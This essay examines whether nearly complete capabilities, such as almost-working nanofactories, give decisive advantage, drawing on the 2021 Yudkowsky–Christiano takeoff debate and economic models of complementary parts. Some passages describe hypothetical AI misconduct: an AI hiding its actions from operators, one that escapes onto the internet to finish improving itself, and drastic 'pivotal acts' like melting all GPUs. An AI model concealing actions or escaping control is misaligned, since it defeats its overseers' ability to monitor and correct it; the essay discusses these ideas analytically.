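# Whether a Nearly Complete Capability, Such as Almost-Buildable Nanotechnology, Gives a Decisive Advantage

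## What counts as nearly complete, and what counts as decisive

A near-complete capability is a technology, or an AI system, that has most but not all of what it needs for full use. People who study the risks of advanced AI disagree about how much power such a capability confers. The answer affects how much warning the world would get. If almost having a world-changing technology is almost as good as having it, the last few steps before it should be dramatic and hard to miss, but otherwise they could seem minor.

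Suppose a laboratory has an AI that can design most of a molecular factory, a machine that would build other machines by placing atoms and molecules precisely. The designs are nearly right, but a factory built from them would not work. A year later, a second laboratory has an AI whose designs do work. Does the first laboratory have most of the second's power, a little of it, or none? Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the 2000s, described a laboratory much like the first in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), the transcript of an exchange with Paul Christiano. Christiano works on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what their makers intend. As a stand-in for what a good enough factory could do, Yudkowsky used the task of making two strawberries identical down to the cell and putting them on a plate. He called this a euphemism for the more drastic uses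 he had in mind.

### Molecular nanotechnology

Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed way of making machines by precisely placing atoms or molecules. The engineer K. Eric Drexler made the idea famous in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He later preferred the name "atomically precise manufacturing", and in *The physical basis of high-throughput atomically precise manufacturing* he describes it as guiding the motion of reactive molecules so that they build larger and larger components.

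Most of what people now sell or study as nanotechnology falls outside atomically precise manufacturing. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy counts carbon nanotubes, DNA origami (strands of DNA folded into shapes) and scanning tunnelling microscopes as nanotechnology in the broad sense, but not as atomically precise manufacturing, because none of them lets anyone program the production of objects large enough to see. The Foresight Institute likewise reserves the term "atomically precise manufacturing" for Drexler's version, to distinguish it from the coarser kinds already in laboratories and shops. Open Philanthropy also distinguishes the 1986 concept, with its tiny mobile "assemblers", from atomically precise manufacturing in general. Writers on AI seldom make these distinctions. Yudkowsky, for example, refers to nanofactories, nanosystems and nanomachines more or less interchangeably. Nobody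 has built any of them, and the Nobel laureate chemist Richard Smalley argued in the early 2000s that assemblers are physically impossible.

The debate about AI takes a non-existent technology as its standard example partly because it inherited the example from older writing about weapons. Gubrud, in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, reasoned that a state with factories able to copy themselves could double its arsenal repeatedly at very low cost. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, later gave superintelligence and advanced molecular nanotechnology as two examples of a decisive technological advantage, and Bostrom (2009) wrote that such nanotechnology might make possible weapons that dwarf thermonuclear bombs. Drexler himself spoke of "new and powerful weapons" alongside the benefits, according to GiveWell's (2014) notes of a conversation with him.

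The other part is specific to AI. An AI with a working molecular factory could make physical changes without waiting for customers, regulators and construction firms, whereas even a clever AI that can only give advice has to wait for them. Yudkowsky said that world economic output tends to return to its trend whatever happens, but that an AI building a nanosystem could depart from that trend, with nothing to bring it back.

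Even working nanotechnology would not guarantee dominance. Gubrud, who took the technology seriously, thought it unlikely that any one nation would get far enough ahead. Nanotechnology is useful here mainly as an extreme example: if having nine-tenths of it secures little, that casts doubt on the general claim that nearly complete capabilities have nearly full effects.

### A position and an act

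"Decisive" has two senses in this literature, and they come from different authors.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defined his term "decisive strategic advantage" as a "level of technological and other advantages sufficient to enable complete world domination" (quoted in Takahashi 2023, *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*). Takahashi proposed a stricter test, which requires the holder to have an effective counter to every move its opponents could make. Under that test, the advantage is not decisive if opponents have even one move the holder cannot counter, such as launching missiles from a few submarines that nobody can find.

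On either version, whether an advantage is decisive depends on who else is around. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 but would not be enough today. It adds that domination may be much harder to achieve than destruction, since it may require safety from future attacks as well as present ones.

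More recent writing on AI and national security emphasises the military side of the idea. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) surveys expert statements and identifies a school of thought it calls the dominance doctrine. Its adherents expect the first actor with sufficiently advanced AI to become able to neutralise its rivals quickly, while losing little or nothing itself, and then to keep them neutralised.

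All these versions describe a position that an actor can hold without using, which makes it hard to verify. In Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), one week of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, a participant suggested that the United States may have had a decisive strategic advantage just after the Manhattan Project, when it alone had atomic bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and would probably have survived losing a few cities. The United States never attacked the Soviet Union, so the disagreement could not be settled.

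Yudkowsky's term "pivotal act" refers to actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later", according to the LessWrong page that defines it. Until late 2021, "pivotal" could also cover catastrophes. Yudkowsky calls "pivotal act" a guarded term, meaning that people will be tempted to stretch it and shouldn't. He illustrates the limit with a deck of cards in which the aces are superintelligences, red ones good and black ones fatal, and somebody keeps dealing until an ace turns up. A card that changes the remaining aces from 10 percent red to 90 percent red is pivotal. A card that improves the odds of a red ace from 50 percent to 51 percent is highly desirable but not pivotal, and a card that slows the dealing by one percent isn't pivotal either.

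One of his worked examples uses molecular nanotechnology. An AI with narrow permissions builds a device that scans human brains, and its operators then run fifty researchers as software at ten thousand times normal speed. This alone doesn't save anyone, because the researchers still have to solve the alignment problem and may fail. But they are no longer racing everyone else, and they have practically unlimited time to check their work. A better-known example, from Yudkowsky's 2021 conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, is to build self-replicating nanosystems that function in the open air and use them only to melt all the GPUs, the chips on which developers train AI. *Pivotal act* on Issa Rice's wiki lists this example first.

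Dominance and lasting change can occur separately. An actor might hold a decisive strategic advantage for a decade, do nothing with it, and lose it to a competitor, in which case no pivotal act took place. The fifty fast researchers, meanwhile, might give the world a solution to the alignment problem without ruling anyone. In practice the overlap is large, since anyone who could melt every GPU on Earth could presumably destroy other things too. But the two terms set different standards for how complete a capability must be. An unfinished technology might be enough to dominate a weak opponent and useless against a strong one. Whether it allows a pivotal act depends on the act. For example, a molecular factory that can make only GPU-melting machines is complete enough to melt the GPUs, even though it can't make anything else.

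The definition of "pivotal act" also contains a threshold, so an action that falls just short of it doesn't count as a pivotal act at all. This means that 90 percent of nanotechnology can't allow 90 percent of a pivotal act, but only because of how the term is defined, not because of anything about nanotechnology. According to *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, the definition dates from 2015 and spread with the conversations of 2021, after which people began applying the term to anything that delays powerful AI for a few years or decades. A commenter there objected that the concept puts an artificial break into a continuous range of actions. Another answered that no smooth process leads from the present to a good future without some deliberate event of this kind. Their disagreement about the definition is a version of the dispute about near-complete capabilities.

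### Four meanings of "90 percent of the way"

People who say that a technology is 90 percent of the way there may be counting any of several things.

People who call a capability nearly complete may mean that it has most of the necessary parts or insights, or that it performs nearly as well as the complete version on some test. Yudkowsky denies that the first implies the second. He argues that a precursor, an earlier and weaker system, can have 19 of the 20 critical insights of a later one without performing 95 percent as well.

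A score also depends on the scale used to measure it. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander's account of the debate, describes a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. In one year it goes from 5 to 15, and a specialist journal takes mild notice. The same tripling later takes it from 66 to 200, and society changes completely. A year before reaching 200, the AI had covered about six-sevenths of the time and had a third of its final score.

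The third measure people use is time. Christiano uses it when he says that if an AI able to take over the world is worth training at some price, a weaker one was almost certainly worth training six months earlier at half the price.

The fourth is the chance that the thing works. Yudkowsky distinguishes this from a score in a remark about AI systems that hide their actions from their operators. A system that expects to conceal 95 percent of its actions is in a very different situation from one that is fairly sure it can conceal all of them, which in turn differs from one that is certain it can.

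These measures can give very different results. In an example with invented numbers, the first laboratory's factory has twenty subsystems and nineteen of them work, so it is 95 percent complete by parts. The twentieth loads fresh atoms onto the tools after each use. Without it, the factory stops after placing one round of atoms, so its score measured in finished products is zero.

If a laboratory has worked on a project for ten years and the last subsystem takes three more months, the project is now nearly 98 percent complete, measured by time. If the subsystem takes fifteen more years, the project is now 40 percent complete. The machine is the same in both cases, and the engineers can't tell which percentage applies until they have finished, so this measure is a poor guide for decisions during the project.

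Now suppose they install a candidate for the twentieth subsystem and estimate a 90 percent chance that it works. The machine will either run or stall when switched on, so the estimate doesn't mean they have nine-tenths of a factory. Even so, a rival who hears about it may start acting as though the factory already existed, which the nineteen working subsystems alone would not have caused.

If the missing twentieth subsystem had instead only polished the finished surfaces, the laboratory might have had 99 percent of the useful output with the same 95 percent of the parts. The count of parts is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show which one the laboratory is in.

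### The 2021 conversations and the speed of takeoff

The argument about near-complete capabilities grew out of an older one about speed. In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson expected AI to transform the world gradually, over decades, much as industry had, while Yudkowsky expected the decisive part to take between a few hours and a few years. Christiano extended the gradual view in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*. In 2021 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, released a series of conversations among him, Ngo, Christiano and others. On September 14 of that year, Yudkowsky went through *Takeoff Speeds* section by section in a chat channel, and Christiano joined him that evening to argue about it. Their exchange is informal, but it remains the fullest statement of the disagreement.

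Takeoff is the passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. Christiano calls a takeoff slow if there is a complete four-year period in which world output doubles before there is a one-year period in which it doubles. A takeoff is fast if the four-year doubling never happens. World output now doubles about every 25 years, which is growth of a little under 3 percent a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 percent, so even a slow takeoff would bring far faster growth than any in economic history. Alexander reports that Christiano gives a fast takeoff a probability of about one in three.

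Yudkowsky was willing to argue that no such four-year doubling would come first, but he disliked using economic growth as the measure. He expected growth to stay at around 5 percent a year until an AI killed everyone, so the explosive part would never appear in economic data. His objection partly applies here, because an unfinished molecular factory could upset the military balance without noticeably adding to world output, and a very good translation program could raise output with no military effect. Evidence about the speed of takeoff therefore bears only indirectly on near-complete capabilities.

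Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree directly about one sentence in Christiano's essay. Christiano wrote that an AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would already transform the world, bringing "growth (almost) as fast and military capabilities (almost) as great". Yudkowsky called this "a massively invalid reasoning step".

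## The case for almost equal effects, and the case against

### Christiano's argument

The sentence Yudkowsky attacked is the last step of a short argument. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, reasoned roughly as follows:

1. It is easier to work out how to make a slightly worse version of something than to make the thing itself. So before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one.
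2. People who build AI systems want them to be useful. If some property would make a system far more useful, they will put it in as early as they can, even if the system then costs more or runs more slowly. Usefulness should therefore rise smoothly.
3. The slightly worse AI will therefore have almost the same effects as the incredibly intelligent one, on economic growth and on military power alike.

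Christiano applied the same pattern to several related questions, and Yudkowsky addressed each of them in Yudkowsky and Christiano. Christiano argued that before there is an AI that is great at improving itself, there will be one that is mediocre at it. Humans will be adding only a little to a production process's output by the time they drop out of it completely, so their departure won't cause a jump. If an AI would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, somebody else could have spent less money earlier to get a pretty large military advantage, and then used it to take the owner's things.

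If "slightly worse" means that the AI lacks a few of the parts or insights of the later one, step 1 is close to certain but step 3 is doubtful, since the imaginary factory with nineteen working subsystems out of twenty made nothing. If it means that the AI performs almost as well, step 3 is close to true by definition, but step 1 is no longer obvious, because a machine might go from useless to excellent without ever being nine-tenths as good. Step 1 then needs support from step 2, so the argument depends heavily on there being enough builders working on the thing that later turns out to matter.

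In 2021 Yudkowsky asked Christiano whether his view ruled out a world-ending prototype that had not been preceded by a trillion-dollar prototype with 90 percent of the technology. Christiano answered in terms of performance. He believed that whatever the final system did, earlier systems could have done practically the same thing, but he had no strong view about "containing 90% of the technology". He gave the example of "foom", the participants' slang for an AI improving itself at an accelerating rate until it is far beyond human ability. If the final system could foom in a day, he said, then a system from years earlier could have done it in a month, and that earlier system would have been the one to foom.

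Showing that 95 percent of the parts can yield very little doesn't refute this version of Christiano's view, because he isn't counting parts. But he now needs a reason to expect a long series of systems whose performance improves gradually, and his reason is mostly historical. Ajeya Cotra, who was then forecasting AI progress at Open Philanthropy, explained it on his behalf in their September 22 to 24 conversation with Yudkowsky. She said that new things do happen for the first time, but at small scale and in poor prototypes, and that they have a big impact only after a lot of investment. Christiano thinks AI's equivalent of the first flight has already happened. He expects smooth progress on measures that many people are trying hard to improve, such as the cost of travelling a mile, but makes no such prediction about measures that almost nobody is working on.

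### Three gaps between technology and effect

Yudkowsky gave three reasons why most of a technology might bring very little of its effect.

One argument is that parts don't turn into ability at a fixed rate. If the list of parts includes matrix multiplication and every other standard ingredient, almost any new AI looks like a small addition to the last one, yet some, like the Go program AlphaGo, perform far above the trend. Yudkowsky compared doing science to building with Lego in another of the 2021 conversations (Ngo and Yudkowsky, 2021). He said that some steps are very shallow, many are medium and an occasional one is very deep, and that nothing works until all the blocks are available.

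The world can also respond in jumps even when ability rises smoothly. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day does little good if nearly all of the delay comes from regulators. In the September 21 conversation with Christiano and Cotra, Yudkowsky said that a driverless car that can handle 99 percent of road situations is "economically almost worthless". He added that such cars would work well in a new city with fenced roads and no other traffic, if anyone would allow such a city. The last 1 percent therefore matters so much partly because nobody will change the road system to suit cars that can handle only the other 99 percent.

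The owners of a technology also respond to thresholds. An AI that can hide only part of what it does has a reason to do nothing suspicious yet. The operators of an AI whose nanofactory designs are not quite good enough have a similar reason to keep quiet, because a demonstration would attract unwelcome attention and the designs would not save the world. In both cases the partial capability has less effect than it could, because whoever has it is waiting for the complete version.

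Christiano thought Yudkowsky was wrong to focus on housing and medicine, which are slow and heavily regulated. He expected explosive growth to begin in factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines, where improvements meet less resistance. He thought it unlikely that every country would refuse to build such things. He also disagreed about why the AI of 2021 had so few uses. Yudkowsky said that the language model GPT-3 was "not quite right and not quite complete". Christiano said that it was dumb, and that this mattered much more than whether it covered every case. A dumb system becomes more useful as it gets smarter, without having to wait for a last piece as an incomplete one might.

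The remaining gap comes from self-improvement. An AI that speeds up AI research can use the gains to improve itself further, and this process can behave very differently on either side of a threshold, as a nuclear pile does. Yudkowsky sketched how this might happen, starting with a precursor that helps with a dozen experiments inside a company. The company then sets the next version to work on its own design and, excited by the results, gives it ten times the computing power. That version becomes general enough to notice that there are humans it should hide from, and it finishes improving itself elsewhere on the internet.

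Yudkowsky meant this story as a counterexample, not a forecast. In it, a precursor contains 95 percent of the code but has nowhere near 95 percent of the impact. If step 3 is supposed to follow from step 1 alone, he is right that one coherent story like this shows it doesn't. But step 3 could still be true, and Christiano can reply that technologies usually turn out his way, which one imagined story can't refute. Yudkowsky therefore also made the stronger claim that design precursors with 95 percent of the technology often fail to have even 10 percent of the impact, and said he had trouble thinking of a clear case where they did.

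### Amazon and Bitcoin

Two of his cases come from business. He asked where we can find an earlier company that had 95 percent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has 10 percent of Amazon's market value, or a cryptocurrency that came out a year before Bitcoin, had all but one of the ideas of Bitcoin's inventor, and handled 10 percent as many transactions.

These are rhetorical questions, and he gave no count of the ideas in either case. Even if the answer to both is "nowhere", it isn't clear how much we can learn from that about technology. Customers who can choose between two online shops will mostly go to the better one, even if it is only slightly better. A near-Amazon could therefore end up with a tiny share of the market even though, without Amazon, it would have served people nearly as well. Its value would be low because Amazon exists, not because its ideas are weak. Christiano's argument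 is about a different situation, in which the precursor arrives first and has no competitors for a while.

Still, the Amazon case has some bearing on decisive advantage, because decisive advantage depends on position relative to rivals. If two states are competing and the slightly better weapon wins nearly everything, the state with the slightly worse one has little power even though it has most of the technology. The example is a poor guide to what near-complete technology can do by itself, but a better one to what it is worth when a rival has the complete version.

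Bitcoin fits the point about environments better than the point about ideas. Yudkowsky said that a 10 percent better version of e-gold, an older digital currency, would have been useless because e-gold was already illegal. He said Bitcoin's advantage was that it could ignore regulators for long enough to grow. This looks like a threshold, since a currency that can almost withstand regulators is very different from one that can.

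But Bitcoin took more than a decade to go from its first description in 2008 to a total value of a trillion dollars. Whatever effect the last idea had came gradually, and other people had years to copy the design or legislate against it. Christiano says that innovations generally start small and come to resemble ordinary industries as they scale up. He also said that Bitcoin was small even compared with the AI industry of 2021. So the case supports Yudkowsky's view that a similar precursor need not have a similar effect, but also Christiano's view that the effect arrives gradually.

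Yudkowsky himself came close to supplying a case in which almost having a technology has almost the same effect as having it. He granted that some industries, with chipmaking as his main example, advance through many small innovations, each improving some benchmark a little, with many firms competing to invest. Last year's processor has most of this year's technology and does most of the same work. He objected that AI need not develop this way. He also conceded that whole industries "do sometimes make some money along the way" to their greatest achievement, even if no single company had 90 percent of Amazon's website and 10 percent of its value.

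### Chimpanzees and humans

Yudkowsky put much more weight on a biological example. Chimpanzees have not built a spaceship that can get even a tenth of the way to the Moon, and he estimated that they have less than 10 percent of the human impact on the environment despite having at least 95 percent of the human "brain tech".

Christiano had answered this example in the 2018 essay. Chimpanzees are nearly useless, he wrote, because nothing was optimising them to be useful. Evolution selects for survival and reproduction, which change smoothly, but other traits can change very suddenly along the way. Features of human inventions that nobody is trying to improve also often change rapidly. The people who build AI will be trying to make it useful, so its usefulness should change smoothly, as survival and reproduction do under evolution.

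He backed this up with a remark about probability. Suppose that before considering chimpanzees, someone gives probability *p* to Christiano's explanation that abilities evolution wasn't selecting for can appear suddenly. If intelligence is a smooth technology when people aim at it, the sudden rise of humans had a probability of at least *p*, because the explanation predicts it. If intelligence is a jumpy technology, that probability was at most 1. The evidence can therefore favour jumpiness by a factor of at most 1/*p*. Someone who gave the explanation a probability of one half should shift their odds by a factor of at most 2.

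Yudkowsky replied that theories which explain away the few awkward data points often deserve a low prior probability. If *p* is one in twenty, the factor could be as large as twenty. Neither side disputes that evolution did not select for engineering ability. It is unclear whether this is enough to explain so large a gap, and neither had a calculation to settle it.

Yudkowsky's main rejoinder was that natural selection works by adding genes, and not very many of them. If humans gained so many abilities at once, from making hand axes to nuclear engineering, then some fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like brain must be able to produce them all. That would be true whatever evolution was selecting for, so human designers could come across the same change. Christiano's reply to this kind of point was that designers would come across it early, because they would be looking for it, and that the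 first AI with a general ability to learn would therefore be weaker than a human. Yudkowsky called this "very plausibly true", but he denied that it would then take years to get from the weak general system to a dangerous one, particularly if its owners responded to the exciting result by giving it a hundred times the computing power.

The two men also disagreed about what separates a chimpanzee from a human. On September 21 Christiano guessed that it was primarily brain size, or the number of neurons. Based on the effect of brain size among humans, he had estimated that a chimpanzee would fall about four standard deviations below the human average, like a person with an IQ of 40. He had expected chimpanzees to do much worse. Yudkowsky objected that the comparison was unfair because people with an IQ of 40 mostly have damaged brains, not small ones. He also argued that if size were what mattered,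 elephants should have developed human-level intelligence first, since their brains weigh three or four times as much as ours. Cotra pointed out that elephants have fewer synapses, the connections between neurons. Yudkowsky thought that elephants could have grown more synapses with little extra difficulty, and that early dinosaurs should have done so long before, unless they lacked some improvement in the brain's design that made extra size useful.

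Under questioning from Cotra, however, Yudkowsky said that his model did not strictly require a major new design between the common ancestor and humans, and that most of the important improvements could already have been in place. This weakens the chimpanzee as an example of a missing part. If humans mainly have more of what chimpanzees have, then the chimpanzee resembles a small but complete factory rather than one with nineteen of its twenty subsystems. It is still a good example of steepness, since humans have roughly three times as much brain and a vastly greater effect on the planet. Yudkowsky accepted that this would matter for AI. He said intelligence would be "less scary" in a world where evolution simply added more of the same and got predictable returns.

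In Ngo and Yudkowsky, Richard Ngo suggested a different reason why humans pulled away so suddenly. Culture was a sharp threshold for our ancestors because no other intelligent species already had a culture they could learn from. With AI, by contrast, humans will be filling in whatever the systems can't do at every stage, so the systems' effects should build up more gradually. This seems to me the most useful reply to the chimpanzee example because it identifies a specific difference between the two cases.

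Yudkowsky partly agreed. He said that humans combined with one new machine ability would create profitable businesses, but the owners would take the profits and stop there, and nothing that required many new abilities at once would happen.

### Partial nanotechnology in the 2021 logs

In his comments on the essay, Yudkowsky pictured the AI that kills everyone as the one that foomed and got nanotechnology, and he denied that the AI from six months earlier would have managed 95 percent of either. A week later, he told Christiano that having 95 percent of the technology for inventing a self-replicating organism, such as an artificial bacterium, would not bring even 10 percent of the impact.

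Yudkowsky's conversation with Ngo goes into more detail, though it concerns the ability to invent nanotechnology rather than half-finished machines. Ngo proposed that a program like AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, does only a small part of the work of inventing nanotechnology, because it can't come up with new abstract concepts. Yudkowsky agreed, and said this was why DeepMind had not taken over the world the year before. He said AlphaFold lacked the concepts, the machinery for inventing them, and the machinery for doing anything with them.

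Ngo expected people to find increasingly clever ways around such limits. If there were too few simulations to train one narrow system, they might train another system to help produce more. Yudkowsky thought this was circular, because if there aren't enough examples to train the first system, there aren't enough to train a second one to produce more. He argued that physical tests are expensive and simulations are worse.

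By the end, Ngo was more sympathetic to the idea that general intelligence would bring a sharp discontinuity. But he also expected it to take longer to arrive, leaving more time to do interesting things with narrow AI, so he thought the example counted less against Christiano than against people who expected general AI soon. Yudkowsky said he would be surprised by a system that did good science by having ten thousand shallow thoughts a minute instead of one deep thought an hour, but he couldn't absolutely rule it out. Neither of them worked through a particular nanotechnology project to see how much of it a narrow system could do.

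### How much earlier the precursor comes

Both sides accept the weak claim that precursors will exist. They disagree about the stronger claim that precursors will have effects in proportion to how nearly complete they are. Yudkowsky guaranteed that after any fast takeoff, people could look back and find earlier systems that had foreshadowed the last one. He allowed that somebody might make a great deal of money for six months from a superhuman translator, but he didn't think this would change the final outcome.

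Much of the remaining disagreement is about how much time separates a nearly complete capability from a complete one. Smooth progress guarantees that something nearly as good came first, but not that anyone had time to use it. Yudkowsky noted that an almost critical nuclear pile existed only an hour before the first critical one. Scott Alexander makes a similar point in *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, using the face of Mount Everest as an example of a slope that is continuous but too steep to ski down safely. He was discussing a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who predicted about three years between AI that can do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them.

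On September 21 Christiano said it was obvious that an AI able to foom in two years would come before one able to foom in two hours. Yudkowsky agreed, but they disagreed about whether the slower system would come more than two years earlier. If it didn't, the faster system could overtake it before the slower one finished.

Christiano guessed that the time needed might halve each year. Going from a month to a day is a factor of about 30, or five halvings, so the one-month system would arrive about five years before the one-day system. Going from two years to two hours is a factor of nearly 9,000, which would take about thirteen years. Under the same assumption, waiting a year for a better system halves the time needed, which saves more than a year only if the present system needs more than two years. The first AI to finish would therefore be one that took between one and two years, and it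 would finish before any two-hour system existed.

All of this assumes that the early systems can foom, however slowly. Yudkowsky doubted that GPT-3 could, even with a billion times longer to think. Christiano agreed about GPT-3, which would just go on producing text, but he thought the minimum level of capability needed was probably not hard to reach. Cotra suggested that for both men the time needed to foom starts at infinity and at some point becomes finite. Yudkowsky expects it to drop straight to a fairly small number, while Christiano expects a large number that then shrinks. Christiano said this was probably the main disagreement.

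He expected a large number because he thought AI should overtake human researchers when it is about as fast as they are. If human-led progress doubles the output of AI every year, then AI should take over when it can double its own output in about a year, and he saw no reason why this would happen only once it could do so in ten seconds. Yudkowsky didn't accept that the two speeds could be compared in this way. He asked when in prehistory human intelligence had been exactly as fast as evolution.

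Carl Shulman, another participant, argued that a sudden leap in algorithms would be a "separate, additional miracle". Feedback from AI into AI research can produce very rapid acceleration on its own, so a forecast that also requires an unusually large leap at the same time should get a much lower probability. Rob Bensinger of MIRI had asked why the history of ships and bridges should be much evidence here, when the existence of a powerful new algorithm is a fact of computer science. Both points seem sound. Past technologies are evidence of how rarely a large leap catches a well-funded field by surprise, but not of whether such an algorithm exists.

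Christiano thought a hard takeoff very likely if people were unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research and then one day changed their minds. He would also move towards Yudkowsky's position if the world had spent only 100 billion dollars on the research in total and then spent a trillion in a single year. In either case the precursors would have existed without anyone making full use of them. Yudkowsky thought something like this was normal, because important advances often come from parts of a field where too few people are investing to guarantee that anyone has tried the previous step.

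Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding a prediction they disagreed on that could be tested before it was too late to matter. One candidate was that a machine would prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers, before AI had done much for the economy. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that an automated proof would come before world output was growing at a sustained 7 percent a year. Yudkowsky put the chance of a proof before the end of the world at perhaps 65 percent if the end was a long way off, and 40 percent if it was about five years away.

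If the two men's numbers are treated as forecasts of the same event, a proof that came before such growth would favour Yudkowsky's picture by a factor of only 1.2 to 2. Christiano soon added that such a proof would not surprise him much, because he didn't know where formal mathematics belonged among the useful things AI might do.

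## When one missing part holds back the rest

Yudkowsky compares science to Lego in which nothing works until every block is available, while Christiano expects a slightly worse AI to do slightly less. Both are claims about how parts combine. Economists distinguish two extremes. Parts are substitutes if more of one can make up for less of another. If one in ten panels on a solar roof fails, for example, the roof still produces about 90 percent of its power. Parts are complements if the result needs each of them. A car without a fuel pump has well over 90 percent of its parts but can't run, and adding more of the other parts doesn't help.

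Most machines and projects fall somewhere in between, and economists have a formula that covers the whole range. If $n$ parts have qualities $x_1$ to $x_n$, each between 0 and 1, performance is

$$y = \left(\frac{x_1^{\rho} + x_2^{\rho} + \dots + x_n^{\rho}}{n}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

The number ρ sets how easily the parts replace one another. At 1, performance is a plain average and the parts are perfect substitutes. As ρ falls, the worst part counts for more and more, until at minus infinity performance equals the quality of the worst part. For the imaginary factory with twenty subsystems, nineteen of them perfect, the formula gives these results:

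| ρ | Performance if the twentieth works at 10 percent | Performance if the twentieth is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.5% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 93% | 90% |
| −1 | 69% | 0 |
| −10 | 13% | 0 |
| minus infinity | 10% | 0 |

At ρ = −1, the factory loses less than a third of its performance if the twentieth subsystem works at a tenth of its proper quality, but loses all of it if that subsystem is missing. Being able to supply even a poor version of the missing part can therefore matter a great deal.

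### Twenty steps in a row

Suppose a process has twenty steps, all of them necessary, and each works 95 percent of the time regardless of the others. The chance that they all work is 0.95 to the twentieth power, or about 36 percent. If each step works 99 percent of the time, the chance is 82 percent, so a gain of four percentage points per step more than doubles the chance of success. If one step never works, the chance is zero, however good the other nineteen are. Longer processes need more reliable steps. Two hundred steps at 99 percent all work only 13 percent of the time, which is one reason error rates matter so much in molecular assembly.

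The economist Michael Kremer, in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993), built a theory of production on this multiplication. He named it after the seals that failed in the cold and destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of other components. Each worker in his model has a quality $q$, the share of the product's full value that survives that worker's task on average. A $q$ of 0.95 could describe someone who ruins one product in twenty and does the rest perfectly, or someone who always takes 5 percent off the value. Expected output is

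$$y = k^{\alpha} \, (q_1 q_2 \cdots q_n) \, nB$$

where $n$ is the number of tasks, $k$ is the amount of capital, α sets how much capital matters, and $B$ is what each worker would produce with one unit of capital if nobody made mistakes.

Kremer assumes that quantity can't substitute for quality within one production line, so two mediocre chefs can't replace one good one in a restaurant. Under the same assumption, a laboratory can't make up for a missing part by doubling the others.

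Because the qualities of the tasks are multiplied together, improving one task also adds more value when the others are done well. If nineteen tasks are perfect, raising the quality of the twentieth from 0.5 to 1 adds half the full value of the output. If the other nineteen are each at 0.95, the same improvement adds only 19 percent. Kremer concludes that firms with the best workers in every other job will bid the most for a good worker in the last one. By the same reasoning, whoever has nineteen of the twenty parts of a technology has the strongest incentive to buy, copy or steal the twentieth, even though the nineteen may be useless without it.

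Kremer used the theory to explain why small differences in skill might go with huge differences in income. He cited a study of early twentieth-century cotton mills in which one New England worker did as much work as nearly six Greek, Japanese, Indian or Chinese workers on the same equipment. Capital widens such gaps because firms don't want to put expensive equipment where mistakes are likely. With twenty tasks and an α of one third, wages at a firm whose workers all have a skill level of 0.99 are about 3.4 times those at a firm where the level is 0.95, compared with 2.3 times without capital. *The Weak Link Theory of Economic Development* (Jones, 2007) used similar reasoning to help explain why income per person in the richest countries is more than fifty times that in the poorest. Kremer granted that each of the facts he explained could have other causes. Even if he and Jones are right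 about national incomes, the parts of a particular technology may not be strict complements. Kremer himself mentions that clothes with slight imperfections still sell for half price.

The figure of 36 percent also assumes that nobody catches a mistake before the end. Kremer considers a version in which people check the work between stages, as when Rembrandt painted the face and hands only if his assistants had done the rest acceptably. Suppose a builder needs one finished product from the twenty-step process, and each step works 95 percent of the time. If the builder can test every step and redo the ones that fail, the job takes about 21 steps on average. If a failed step ruins the piece but the builder notices immediately, it takes about 36 steps. If the builder can test only the finished piece, it takes about 56 steps. A builder who can try again therefore uses more time and materials when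 steps are unreliable, but still gets the product. Checking doesn't help if one step never works, or if there can be only one attempt, as with a surprise attack.

### Amdahl's law

Missing parts do less damage when the parts are stages of a job and what matters is speed. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made the basic argument in 1967, about the limits of adding processors to a computer. If a machine speeds up a fraction $p$ of a job by a factor $s$, the whole job speeds up by

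$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Making 90 percent of a job ten times faster makes the whole job 5.3 times faster. Making that 90 percent a hundred times faster makes the whole job 9.2 times faster. Even if that 90 percent becomes instantaneous, the whole job is only ten times faster, because the remaining tenth takes as long as before.

A tenfold gain across the economy would be larger than most of the changes historians call revolutions, but small compared with what could happen once the last tenth was automated too, since nothing in the formula would then limit the speed. In the 2021 argument, Christiano can therefore say that the nearly complete system had an enormous effect, and Yudkowsky can say that this effect was tiny compared with that of the complete one.

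Christiano doesn't expect a jump when people leave a process completely, because he thinks they will be adding little by then. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky said this poorly described how horses stopped pulling vehicles, or how people dropped out of top-level Go. In Amdahl's terms, Christiano assumes that machines can already do the last tenth, only somewhat worse than people. The owner can then drop the people whenever the gain in speed is worth the loss in quality, and will probably do so before the gap is large. If machines can't do the last tenth at all, people limit the speed of the whole process until machines can.

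### Why complements support both sides

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, describe how Google DeepMind plans to make very capable AI safe. Their plan relies on testing safety methods on each generation of AI before the next one arrives, so they need to assume that general abilities will rise fairly smoothly with computing power, data and research effort, without huge jumps. They don't assume that progress will be smooth over calendar time, because AI that does research could greatly speed it up.

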